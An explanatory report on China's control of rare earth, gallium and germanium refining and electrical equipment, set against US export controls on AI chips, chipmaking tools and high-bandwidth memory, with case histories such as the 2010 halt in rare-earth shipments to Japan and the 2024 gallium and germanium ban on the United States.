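# China's leverage over AI hardware: rare earths, gallium, germanium and electrical equipment

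## The materials, machines and licences behind AI hardware

AI hardware is the equipment on which companies train and run artificial-intelligence models. Its central component is the AI accelerator, a chip that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The hardware also includes memory, servers, optical cables and the transformers that bring in power from the grid. No country makes all of this. The United States and a few partners design the most advanced chips, build the machines that produce them and run the factories. China refines most of several metals that these industries need, and it makes much of the world's electrical equipment. The United States restricted China's access to AI chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022, and China began to restrict exports of metals in 2023. A truce in late 2025 suspended several of the measures.

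### From ore to data centre

Rare earths are seventeen metallic elements (the lanthanides, scandium and yttrium) that occur together and are hard to separate. The scarcer ones, such as dysprosium and terbium, are called heavy rare earths. Gallium and germanium are mostly by-products. Refiners recover gallium while processing aluminium and zinc, and germanium from zinc and coal. For all of these elements, the decisive step is refining, which turns ore or an industrial by-product into metal or oxide pure enough for manufacturing.

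China dominates processing after decades of building up the industry. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Gallium* (2026). For the rare earths used in magnets, the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts China's share at around 60% of mining, above 90% of refining and almost 95% of finished permanent magnets in *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. Other countries mine rare earths but have few places to process them. Business Standard (2025) gives a less precise figure for germanium, reporting that China has more than 75% of refining capacity.

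A chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, lead the wafer market. Chip factories print circuits onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. ASML earned $27.5 billion in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. Three American toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and one Japanese toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, rank behind it.

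American companies design most AI accelerators. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks sales of accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and from Huawei and Cambricon in China. Google and Amazon use outside design partners such as Broadcom, Marvell and Alchip, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains. Almost none of these companies owns a factory for advanced chips, so they send their designs to a foundry (a contract chipmaker), usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC had 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, China's largest foundry, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26 as SMIC Narrows Market* (2026). Those shares include simpler chips for televisions and laptops, so they probably understate TSMC's share of accelerator production.

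An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three firms make it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives their rounded market shares for the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American firm Micron. South Korean companies sell about five-sixths of a part that, by one industry estimate, makes up half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. The Chinese memory maker CXMT raised its share of the ordinary memory market from 4% to 10% in a year but does not yet appear in the HBM ranking. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package, using a process called CoWoS. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, put TSMC's target for this process at 125,000 wafers a month.

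Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble most AI servers. Switches and optical links connect thousands of accelerators. American firms lead in switch chips. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, which moves 102.4 terabits a second, entered volume production in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). But two Chinese firms, InnoLight and Eoptolink, are among the largest makers of the optical modules that turn electrical signals into light, though some of the chips inside come from companies elsewhere, such as Tower in Israel.

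Any sizeable data centre also needs a large power transformer, switchgear and batteries. The transformer is a custom-built unit that changes voltage between the transmission grid and a large user or power plant. China makes more of this electrical equipment than any other country, but buyers can also turn to European, Japanese and South Korean manufacturers.

A cloud company in Virginia is directly exposed to China if it buys transformers or batteries from there. It rarely buys gallium itself, but it does buy servers from Taiwan with Japanese parts that contain Chinese metal. This indirect exposure is much harder to measure because the company's purchasing records cover only its immediate suppliers.

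### US controls from 2022 to 2024

The first US measures targeted individual companies. From 2018 the Trump administration added Chinese firms such as Huawei to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes US export controls, restricted exports of whole classes of goods to all of China. Its rule covered high-performance chips, computers that contain them and the tools essential for making advanced chips. It also limited the help Americans could give to advanced chip production there.

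Nvidia responded by selling China modified versions of its restricted A100 and H100 chips that stayed within the limits. In these versions, the A800 and H800, the chip-to-chip link ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Two further rules in October 2023 restricted those versions too by changing what the bureau measured, and Nvidia responded with another model, the H20. The bureau made these rules enforceable before public comment closed, partly to prevent stockpiling, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The Congressional Research Service cautions that Chinese firms may still be able to stockpile, because the time it takes to write new rules may signal that controls are coming, and temporary licences can let some sales continue after the controls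 take effect.

The December 2024 package of US export controls closed the largest remaining gap, memory. It restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) above a set bandwidth per square millimetre of chip, covered more chipmaking tools and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a think-tank analysis, judged that a successful HBM cut-off would be devastating for China's AI industry. It also reported that SMIC, Huawei and others had used shell companies to keep buying US equipment, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security had a few hundred staff to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. SMIC also made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei without any EUV machine, by exposing each layer several times on older equipment. Washington has since loosened some of the controls, including by opening sales of Nvidia's H200 to China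 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### How US rules reach foreign factories

Most of the goods that Washington wants to keep from China never touch American soil. Two legal devices bring them under US control.

The de minimis threshold is the share of a foreign product's value that controlled US content can make up before the maker needs a US licence to sell the product to a restricted destination. The threshold is 25% in most cases, so a $10 million Japanese machine would exceed it with $3 million of controlled American parts but not with $2 million.

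The foreign direct product rule lets the United States claim authority over the sale of some foreign products made with American technology, software or tools. It can apply to a chip from Taiwan even if the chip contains no American parts. The Trump administration used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed. The bureau writes separate versions of the rule, each for a particular combination of goods, destinations and customers, so not everything made with American tools is covered.

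In December 2024 the bureau extended both rules. Under *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a chipmaking tool can fall under US control because it contains a single chip from a factory that uses American equipment. The bureau concluded from its supply-chain data that practically every chip factory uses such equipment, so exporters must presume that any chip counts. It also cut the de minimis threshold to zero for certain tools that contain a US-origin chip. In principle this could cover every chipmaking tool in the world, including one built in China from Chinese chips. CSIS points out that US officials did not expect Chinese firms in China to comply. The controls work on companies in the United States and allied countries, which have something to lose if they break the rules.

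Much of the US government's control over AI hardware depends on those companies and their governments. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said, "I have to make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan". The bureau exempted 33 countries, including Japan and most EU members, from some of the tool rules. It also exempted exports from any country with equivalent controls. The Dutch government therefore decides whether ASML may ship a machine from the Netherlands, but US rules apply if the company ships from elsewhere. South Korea and Taiwan received no such exemption. CSIS suggests that Seoul may have preferred this, because Beijing has less reason to retaliate against a government that merely submits to American rules than against one that writes its own. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston,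 2025) treats aligning allied law with US aims as a continuing difficulty.

### When a supplier gains power over a buyer

An older view of trade holds that mutual dependence restrains both sides. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye accepted that a state with no substitute for an import is open to pressure, but they expected such imbalances to shrink as other suppliers and routes appeared. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argued that they persist. Economic networks tend to concentrate because each new user gains by joining the hub that everyone else already uses, and no single firm can then leave without serious loss. A state with authority over the hub can use it against others. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines this as a state exploiting its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

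Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use control of a hub against its rivals. In the panopticon effect, the state watches what passes through the hub and learns about them. In the chokepoint effect, it shuts them out. Here, a chokepoint means a stage of a supply chain held by so few suppliers that buyers cannot replace them quickly.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit its position in a network only if it also has laws and agencies that can give orders to the hub. In finance, the United States and its European allies could cut banks off from SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks. On the internet, the United States could collect enormous amounts of data from firms on its territory, but it had no legal machinery for making those firms exclude other countries. Farrell and Newman say the theory does not apply to oil, because there are too many sellers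 for any one of them to control access. They also note that targets adapt. After Washington cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

The theory fits chips better than metals. TSMC and ASML are hubs, with designers, toolmakers and customers arranged around them. A gallium refinery is closer to the simpler case that Keohane and Nye had in mind, a good with one main seller and no ready substitute. This difference affects how long the power lasts, because network effects protect a hub, while a refinery relies mainly on the cost and difficulty of building another one.

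### Five tests of leverage

How much a cut-off would hurt depends on how concentrated supply is, how easily buyers can use something else, how long it takes to establish a replacement source, whether the supplier can enforce the cut-off, and what the supplier would lose. A hypothetical example shows how these factors interact.

Suppose a country, Arvia, refines 90 of the 100 tonnes of a certain metal that the world produces each year. Belmark buys 20 tonnes, all from Arvia, which its factories use to make machines worth $2 billion. Arvia then stops selling to Belmark. Refining is so concentrated that Belmark has no other supplier, because the 10 tonnes refined elsewhere are under contract to other buyers. Its engineers can use a different metal for a quarter of their needs, so Belmark needs only 15 tonnes. A stockpile of 5 tonnes reduces the first year's gap to 10. Traders in a third country,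 Corvo, quietly resell 6 tonnes of Arvian metal to Belmark, which leaves a gap of 4 tonnes, a fifth of normal use. If output falls in proportion, Belmark loses $400 million worth of machines.

In the second year the stockpile is gone, the gap is 9 tonnes and Belmark loses $900 million. The annual loss stays at that level until Belmark finishes its own refinery, say after three years. If Arvia had been able to stop the resales through Corvo, Belmark would have lost $1 billion in the first year alone. At $200 a kilogram, Arvia gives up at most $4 million a year in sales, far less than Belmark loses, but it also loses the customer permanently once the new refinery opens. And if Arvia's factories run on Belmark's machines, Belmark can restrict those in return. Counter-leverage is this ability to respond to restrictions with restrictions damaging enough to change the other side's conduct.

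Data exist for most of the tests. The IEA ranks minerals by a similar method, and gallium, germanium, yttrium and the magnet rare earths are among the most exposed. By-products score badly because producers don't smelt more aluminium when gallium becomes expensive. On replacement, the IEA finds that a refining project outside the dominant country costs 20% to over 150% more to build and around 50% more to run. It also finds that only one or two specialised suppliers provide the equipment for refining gallium to very high purity.

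Enforcement is harder to observe, but prices are indirect evidence of it. In spring 2026, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. If resale were easy, traders would have closed much of that gap.

A country that withholds critical minerals loses little revenue, because the markets are small. The minerals are also usually a tiny part of the final product's price; tripling rare-earth prices would add 0.1% to the cost of a car. Withholding accelerators means giving up sales of products that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so US policy from the start left room for American firms to sell China less advanced technology.

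### Licences, bans and extraterritorial controls

Governments restrict supply through several legal measures, and the choice of measure affects how much gets through. The mildest is a licence requirement, which usually applies to dual-use items, meaning goods or technologies with both civilian and military uses. Arvia's exporters would have to apply before shipping, and its ministry could approve, refuse or delay the application. In China that ministry is the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which writes the export-control announcements and issues the licences. Some governments also grant a general licence, a standing permission that covers many shipments. Even under a generous licensing system, the supplier can learn from applications who buys the metal and what for, which is an example of the panopticon effect.

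A ban on one country removes the discretion that licensing allows, at least on paper. Arvia would refuse all sales to Belmark but keep selling to Corvo, so the ban would work only as far as Arvia could stop Corvo's traders from reselling to Belmark. In practice, a licence requirement can work much like a ban. The American "ban" on advanced HBM for China is legally a licence requirement, with a stated policy of presuming that applications will be denied.

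An extraterritorial control requires one country's licence for goods made and shipped outside that country. For example, Arvia could forbid a factory in Corvo to sell Belmark a motor containing Arvian metal without Arvia's permission. The American foreign direct product rule works this way, and China announced a rule of the same type in October 2025. Such a control stops Belmark from getting the metal through Corvo only if Corvo's firms obey. Foreign chipmakers have a strong reason to obey the American rules, because defying them risks heavy penalties and the loss of equipment their factories cannot run without. Arvia would need an equally credible threat and a way to detect its metal in finished motors.

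## How China became the main refiner, up to 2022

In 2022 the United States mined 42,500 tons of rare earths, more than any country except China, but produced only 95 tons of refined compounds and metals (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths*, in the U.S. Geological Survey's annual mineral summaries). American companies exported about as much ore and compounds that year as the country mined, mostly to China, and American manufacturers relied on imports for over 95% of the refined material they used.

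Rare earth ore is fairly widespread. China has roughly half the world's known reserves, and in 2025 it mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tons, or 69%. The Chinese figure is an official quota, so it leaves out illegal mining. But magnet makers cannot use the ore until someone has separated it into individual elements.

### Separating elements that behave alike

Rare earths occur mixed together in the same rock. Once dissolved, nearly all of them form ions with the same electric charge, and each ion is only about 1% smaller than the one before it in the periodic table. A chemical that binds to one therefore binds to its neighbour almost as well.

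Miners crush the ore and concentrate the useful minerals. A refinery then breaks down the concentrate with acid or alkali and removes unwanted metals, leaving a watery solution of a dozen or more rare earths. It separates them by solvent extraction, stirring the solution with an oily liquid containing an extractant, a compound that swaps its hydrogen for metal. The mixture then flows into a settling tank, where the oil rises to the top, carrying slightly more of one element than of its neighbour in the periodic table.

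The separation factor measures how strong this preference is. For two elements, m and n, it is

β = (Y_m / X_m) ÷ (Y_n / X_n)

where Y is an element's concentration in the oil and X its concentration in the water after settling. A factor of one means no separation. Most neighbouring rare earths have factors close to one, according to *Separation of Lanthanum from a Rare Earth Chloride Mixture*.

Suppose a tank holds 100 grams of each of two elements and equal volumes of oil and water. If 60 grams of the first element and 50 grams of the second move into the oil, the separation factor is 1.5. The first element then makes up about 55% of the metal in the oil, only slightly more than the 50% at the start.

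So the refinery repeats the step along a row of tanks, with the oil flowing one way and the water the other. In the ideal case, each stage multiplies the ratio between the two elements by the separation factor. For both products to be 99.9% pure, the ratio must go from about 1:1,000 at one end of the row to 1,000:1 at the other. This millionfold change takes about 34 stages at a factor of 1.5, but only six at a factor of 10. A working plant needs more stages than this minimum because it continuously draws off product, and it needs another row for each further split. At the end of a row, stronger acid pulls the metal back out of the oil, and the refinery turns it into an oxide.

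Ames National Laboratory's *Flawless mixer-settler run with CMI diglycolamide REE extractant* describes a test that used 32 stages just to separate lanthanum and cerium from praseodymium and neodymium. *A critical review on solvent extraction of rare earths from aqueous solutions* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) found that commercial plants may use hundreds of stages. Separating every rare earth can take up to 1,000 mixing and settling units.

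All this produces a lot of waste. The extractant releases acid as it takes up metal. Refiners neutralise the acid with ammonia or caustic soda, which leaves large volumes of salty waste water. Many ores also contain thorium and uranium, which end up in the residues. The IEA also lists toxic sludge and air emissions, and notes that some of the damage continues after a mine closes.

Newcomers also struggle to obtain equipment and expertise. The IEA reports that few companies outside China make the specialised machinery, that delivery can take several years, and that there is a lack of even basic data on how the elements divide between oil and water. China banned exports of its rare-earth refining technology in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*.

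A refinery also cannot produce only the valuable elements. Terbium oxide averaged $1,010 a kilogram in 2025, according to Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026), while lanthanum oxide sold for $1. Most ores contain far more of the cheap elements, and a plant that cannot sell them has to recover its costs from a small part of its output.

### Why higher prices bring little gallium or germanium

Gallium is very dilute, though not especially rare. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains 50 parts per million of gallium on average, so a tonne of gallium requires at least 20,000 tonnes of bauxite, which nobody would mine for the gallium alone. Alumina refineries dissolve bauxite in caustic soda to extract aluminium oxide, and some of the gallium dissolves too. The refineries reuse the liquid, so gallium builds up in it, and those with the right equipment can recover the gallium.

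If an alumina refinery sells $500 million of alumina and $10 million of gallium a year, tripling the gallium price raises its total sales by only 4%. The owner will not process more bauxite for that, because the extra alumina would need buyers too. A refinery that currently discards its gallium might install recovery equipment, but that takes time, and the price may fall before the investment pays off. Chinese plants can produce 1,600 tonnes of gallium a year and made about 900 tonnes in 2025, according to the U.S. Geological Survey. Their idle capacity of about 700 tonnes is almost six times the total capacity of all other countries, enough to push prices back down whenever Beijing allows the exports.

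Chinese refiners increased gallium output faster than demand grew in the early 2010s, and prices fell. Kazakhstan stopped primary production in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. The United States had already stopped in 1987.

Germanium comes from zinc ores and from some deposits of lignite, a soft brown coal. Zinc smelters recover it from their residues, and other producers extract it from the ash left after burning the coal. Germanium supply responds weakly to price. For example, a zinc mine in Tennessee whose ore contains germanium has been shut since November 2023, even though the average germanium price almost tripled over the next two years, from $1,392 to $4,100 a kilogram, according to Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*. Germanium is too small a part of the mine's business to decide whether it opens.

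Smelters normally charge mines a fee for turning ore into metal, but the IEA reports that zinc smelting fees have turned negative, which means smelters are paying to process ore. If smelters outside China close, the germanium they produce will be lost too.

The newest figures show how much more concentrated the later stages are:

| Material and stage | China's share of world total | Source |
|---|---|---|
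| All rare earths, mining | 69% (2025) | Johnston |
| Magnet rare earths, mining | 60% (2024) | IEA |
| Magnet rare earths, refining | 91% (2024) | IEA |
| Permanent magnets (sintered) | 94% (2024) | IEA |
| Gallium, primary production | 99% (2025) | U.S. Geological Survey |
| Germanium, refining capacity | above 75% | Business Standard |

Tolcin names China as the leading germanium producer but gives no percentage, because most producers do not publish their output.

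### How the industry moved to China

In the 1980s the United States was the leading producer of rare earths, mainly from the Mountain Pass mine in the California desert. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) reports that by 1994 American and Chinese output differed by only 10,000 tons. Less than ten years later, China was producing more than 80,000 tons and the United States almost nothing.

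Chinese policy had a lot to do with this. According to Wang, Cook and Teixeira's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, the government refunded value-added tax on rare-earth exports from 1985 and had designated rare earths as strategic minerals by 1990. Geology also helped, because southern China has shallow clay deposits that are unusually rich in heavy rare earths. Small operators could wash the metals out of the clay with ammonium sulphate, often without a mill, and much of the growth in output came from these cheap and polluting mines. China did not impose strict environmental rules until the mid-2010s. Vekasi also credits state investment, which probably mattered most in the later stages, where plants cost more and take longer to master.

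Mountain Pass could not compete on those terms. Its owner shut the separation plant in 1998 after a pipeline repeatedly leaked radioactive waste water into the desert. Chinese material was so cheap that there was little reason to pay for a cleaner plant, and the owner stopped mining in 2002.

Beijing then reversed its export policy. It cut the tax refund in 2000, abolished it in 2005 and began taxing rare-earth exports in 2007. It also tightened export quotas year after year. These measures made rare earths cheaper inside China than outside, which gave magnet makers a reason to move there, and some Japanese manufacturers did. In 2005 China made about half the world's sintered permanent magnets, the type that most high-performance motors use.

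By 2010 China produced 97% of the world's rare-earth oxides, according to *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly* (Beattie, 2015). In July of that year MOFCOM cut the export quota for the remaining months by 72%, which reduced the full-year total by almost 40%. The cut was less drastic than it sounds, because exporters had used only 53% of their quota in 2009, according to Dacha Capital data cited by Erickson (2019). But it left little spare quota, and foreign buyers were already nervous when a fishing boat caused a diplomatic crisis.

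### The 2010 dispute with Japan

On 7 September 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. Two days later, Japanese companies reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped. Traders told the Associated Press that the suspension covered only cargoes for Japan, which took about half of China's rare-earth exports (Yuasa 2010, *Traders*).

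China never announced a ban, and a trade official denied one within days, according to Reuters' *China denies rare earth ban on Japan* (2010). Premier Wen Jiabao later repeated that China would not obstruct the trade. The commerce minister suggested that Chinese firms might be holding back shipments out of patriotism. Japan released the captain on 25 September, and some cargoes moved a few days later. In October companies were still reporting extra paperwork and inspections at Chinese ports, according to antidumping.vn's *Japanese minister says China rare earth de facto export ban persists* (2010). Delays continued into November.

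Whether this was a deliberate embargo is still disputed. The main evidence for an embargo is a survey by Japan's trade ministry, in which all 31 responding firms that traded rare earths reported obstacles. Of these firms, 35% said that Chinese customs had refused their exports, and 45% said that customs had stopped goods in the bonded area at the port. Sceptics reply that Japan's import statistics don't show the drop that a ban should have caused, and that the July quota cut explains the shortage.

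Wang and colleagues answer both points. Monthly totals combine cheap cerium with scarce heavy rare earths, and they can hide a stoppage that began late in September and varied from week to week. Industry observers at the time did not expect exporters to use up the quota before late October, and traders said officials had discouraged even firms with unused quota from exporting. In a 2012 article, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, acknowledged that China had halted shipments.

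Fewer than half of the 152 firms that the ministry contacted replied to the survey, and Japanese businesses had reason to exaggerate. Still, the timing, the focus on Japan and the later admission make a deliberate halt much more likely than a coincidence. It is less clear who ordered the halt and whether anyone planned it in advance. Wang and colleagues think officials improvised, using an issue that the two governments had been negotiating over only weeks earlier.

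It is also unclear whether the halt worked. The captain went home four days after shipments stopped, but China had also detained four Japanese citizens and suspended official exchanges. Japanese companies were thought to have enough stock for several months, so fear of a long embargo probably mattered more than any actual shortage. China gained nothing in the larger dispute over the islands, which Japan still controls. In 2012 the Japanese government bought several of them from their private owner. Seaman (2012) pointed out at the time, in *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*, that China did not stop rare-earth shipments during the crisis over that purchase.

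### Prices, the WTO ruling and Japan's response

Prices kept rising long after shipments resumed. Cerium, one of the most common rare earths, rose from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to $150.55 in July 2011, according to HumanProgress. The export quota probably explains why such a cheap metal rose so much. It limited tonnage, so each tonne of cerium an exporter shipped took the place of a tonne of something more valuable. Prices then collapsed, and by 2021 cerium oxide cost $1.54 a kilogram.

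In *Rare Earth Elements and National Security*, a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gholz attributes the recovery to new supply, adjustments by buyers and China's difficulty administering its own restrictions. Beattie adds that Chinese companies undermined the quotas with the same tricks they used to get around other countries' trade barriers.

The European Union, the United States and Japan took the quotas to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2012. China argued that it was conserving a scarce resource and protecting the environment. The WTO rejected this in 2014, finding that the restrictions favoured Chinese industry over foreign buyers. China scrapped the quotas at the start of 2015 and the export taxes a few months later, long after the shortage had ended. The case did not cover the halt in shipments to Japan, which was hard to challenge because China denied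 that it had happened.

In 2010, before the ruling, Japan's trade ministry offered about 42 billion yen ($513 million) in subsidies to cut reliance on China by a third. Of the 160 projects that qualified, 65 aimed to use less of the metals or replace them, 62 were for recycling and only seven were for finding new sources. Japan's state resources agency and the trading house Sojitz also put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company that mines rare earths at home and refines them in Malaysia.

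The effort reduced Japan's dependence on China. Vekasi found that China supplied more than 90% of Japan's rare-earth imports by weight before the dispute and about 60% in early 2018. Japan's total demand also fell, to 30% below its 2010 level, according to the IEA. But the import figures somewhat understate Japan's remaining dependence, because many of the rare earths it bought from Vietnam originally came from Chinese mines. The figures also combine light rare earths with heavy ones, which are harder to replace.

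Vekasi tested whether politics or prices drove the change, using monthly trade data from 2005 to 2014 and an index of supplier diversity that runs from zero (a single supplier) to one (widely spread supply). Japan and the United States both started near 0.2. Japan rose to about 0.6, while the United States ended near 0.4, although American buyers faced similar prices. Vekasi concludes that the embargo itself pushed Japan to diversify. The quota cut came in the same year as the embargo, so their effects are hard to separate, but the comparison with the United States makes the conclusion plausible.

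### How long the leverage lasted

Gholz concluded that even a near-monopoly gives a country only brief power over its customers. That was true of the 2010 halt, when shipments resumed within about two months and prices began to fall within a year. Japan's dependence on China fell more slowly, over most of a decade and with heavy government support.

China remained the main refiner through all of this. High prices had drawn investors back to Mountain Pass, where the American company Molycorp reopened the mine and built a new separation plant. When prices collapsed, the plant could not cover its costs, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. New owners restarted the mine but sent the concentrate to China. From 2021 to 2024, all recorded American imports of terbium compounds and metals came from China, and new plants began to change this only in 2025.

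The fall in prices that ended the crisis also removed the reason to build refineries elsewhere. A supplier in China's position can lose its leverage in a particular dispute within months and regain it a few years later, unless buyers keep paying for alternatives after the shortage ends, as Japan did with Lynas but the United States mostly did not.

### The Export Control Law of 2020

The episode also showed that China's legal tools were weak. The WTO had ruled against its quotas, and customs delays worked only as long as officials could deny them. The Export Control Law, which took effect on 1 December 2020, gave Beijing an open and lasting alternative by creating a single licensing system for military, nuclear and dual-use goods. Beijing can justify this system on grounds of national security, and WTO rules allow more room for security measures than for industrial policy.

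Under the law, the government publishes lists of controlled items, and exporters need a licence to ship them. Applicants must say who will use the goods and for what purpose. Officials can also impose temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted items, ban exports of a controlled item to a particular country, and blacklist foreign buyers who break the rules. Licences let MOFCOM, which handles dual-use items, approve or refuse exports customer by customer, whereas quotas had capped the total tonnage leaving China.

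One article of the law makes people and organisations outside China liable for violating it, but leaves open how Beijing would enforce this abroad. Another allows Beijing to retaliate against any country that "abuses" export controls to harm China's security and interests. China therefore had a legal basis for responding in kind when Washington restricted chip exports in October 2022, but it had not yet placed gallium, germanium or rare earths under the licensing system.

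## Gallium and germanium: licensing in 2023, a ban on the United States in December 2024

In July 2023 MOFCOM announced that gallium and germanium would come under the new licensing system. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States. After the 2023 announcement, leading chipmakers told investors to expect no material impact, according to CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths*. They had some reason for confidence, because an AI processor contains very little of either metal. The metals matter more in the parts that connect processors and supply them with power.

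### Where AI hardware uses the metals

The transistors in an AI processor are mainly silicon, as are the memory chips beside it. The most advanced transistors also contain layers of silicon-germanium, which chipmakers grow from a gas called germane. These layers are nanometres thick, so a wafer that sells for thousands of dollars needs very little germanium. A chip factory could pay many times the usual price for germanium without raising its costs much.

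Gallium matters most in the optical links between servers. Each link has a laser at one end and a detector at the other that turns the light back into electricity. Silicon emits light poorly, so laser makers use compound semiconductors, which are crystals of two or more elements. Gallium arsenide lasers for data links usually emit at around 850 nanometres. They are cheap and suit distances of up to about 100 metres, such as those between nearby racks. Indium phosphide lasers emit at around 1,310 or 1,550 nanometres, where glass fibre absorbs less light, so they can serve links several kilometres long.

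Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in some infrared lasers, according to the U.S. Geological Survey. But changing the wavelength usually means changing the fibre and detectors too, and most indium phosphide lasers still contain some gallium in thin layers. China also began requiring export licences for indium in February 2025 (Wachtmeister, *China’s mineral export restrictions*, 2025). The United States depends less on China for indium, at least directly, since China supplied about 12% of American imports from 2021 to 2024, according to USGS's *Indium* (2026).

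The fibre itself contains germanium. Manufacturers add it to the core to give the glass there a higher refractive index than the glass around it, which keeps light inside the fibre. Tolcin lists fibre optics as the largest use of germanium in the United States, ahead of infrared lenses. Many optical modules also contain silicon-germanium chips, which amplify the weak current from the detector.

Gallium nitride is useful in power conversion. Electricity reaches a large data centre at thousands of volts and the processor at about one volt, and each conversion in between loses some of it as heat. Silicon converters can do this job, but gallium nitride transistors switch faster than silicon ones and withstand higher voltages, so converters that use them can be smaller and waste less power, as USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) explains.

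A cut-off would therefore leave TSMC able to make processors, provided it could still find small amounts of germane gas, but companies would have trouble connecting thousands of those processors. AI companies could probably outbid makers of lamps and toys for the remaining metal. Armed forces would be harder to outbid, because many radars and other military systems have no effective substitute for gallium arsenide or gallium nitride. CSIS argues that Beijing began with gallium because this dependence let it threaten American defence production without doing much damage to its own economy.

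### From licences to a ban

The 2023 rules covered eight gallium items and six germanium items, according to Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023). The list in IEA's *2023 Export controls (gallium and germanium)* includes raw metal, gallium arsenide and the germanium tetrachloride that fibre makers buy, but not finished chips or cables.

From 1 August 2023, exporters had to apply to MOFCOM for licences through their provincial commerce office, according to China Daily's *Export curbs imposed on gallium and germanium*. The U.S. Geological Survey found that the rules made it hard for traders outside China to rebuild their small stocks, because every shipment needed a committed end user.

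The timing of the rules suggests that they were a response to chip restrictions by the United States and its allies, although MOFCOM cited national security and said that they did not target any country. The Netherlands and Japan had joined the American restrictions on chipmaking tools in March 2023. Washington tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, and Beijing announced export licensing for graphite three days later. The link is weaker for antimony, a metal used in flame retardants, ammunition and some semiconductors. China announced licensing for it in August 2024, and Wachtmeister's timeline shows no major American chip measure in the months before.

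On 2 December 2024 the United States announced the package that restricted high-bandwidth memory. The next day China's Ministry of Commerce issued *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), or Announcement 46, which took effect immediately. The timing leaves little doubt that it was a response, although the text does not mention the American package.

Announcement 46 has two clauses. One prohibits exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. Under the other, MOFCOM will not "in principle" permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials (such as synthetic diamond) to the United States, whether the buyer is civilian or military. Graphite exporters face stricter checks on users and uses. The words "in principle" leave room for exceptions, much as the American presumption of denial does. MOFCOM suspended the materials clause in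 November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, while the military clause remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

The notice also makes any organisation or person in any country liable for passing the restricted Chinese items to an American buyer. Earlier Chinese export rules did not ban re-exports so broadly, according to Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US*. A trader in Rotterdam who bought Chinese gallium and resold it to a buyer in Texas could now face punishment in China.

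It is less clear whether the ban covers metal that a foreign company has processed first. The ban applies to items "originally produced" in China, but the notice does not say whether that includes a Japanese wafer made with Chinese gallium. In *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls*, market participants told Fastmarkets that a refiner would probably count as the end user under the licensing rules if it changed the material enough to change its customs code. That would let a European company refine Chinese scrap and sell the metal to an American customer. But the company might lose its Chinese supplier over the sale, a risk that one trader suggested was not worth taking for a small US order.

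### Exports and prices

Foreign buyers stocked up before the licensing rules began. China exported 7.58 tonnes of gallium products in July 2023, nearly five times as much as in June, but exported none in August, according to customs data in the state newspaper Global Times. Shipments resumed as MOFCOM issued licences. Fastmarkets reported that they returned close to their historic volumes, then fell steeply in October 2024.

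Chinese customs data show no direct exports of gallium or germanium to the United States from the start of licensing to the announcement of the ban. The ban was therefore mostly a formality at first, and the Rotterdam gallium price stayed at $470 to $550 a kilogram in the week of the announcement. Wachtmeister found that the Netherlands had also faced a complete ban in practice, without any official measure against it.

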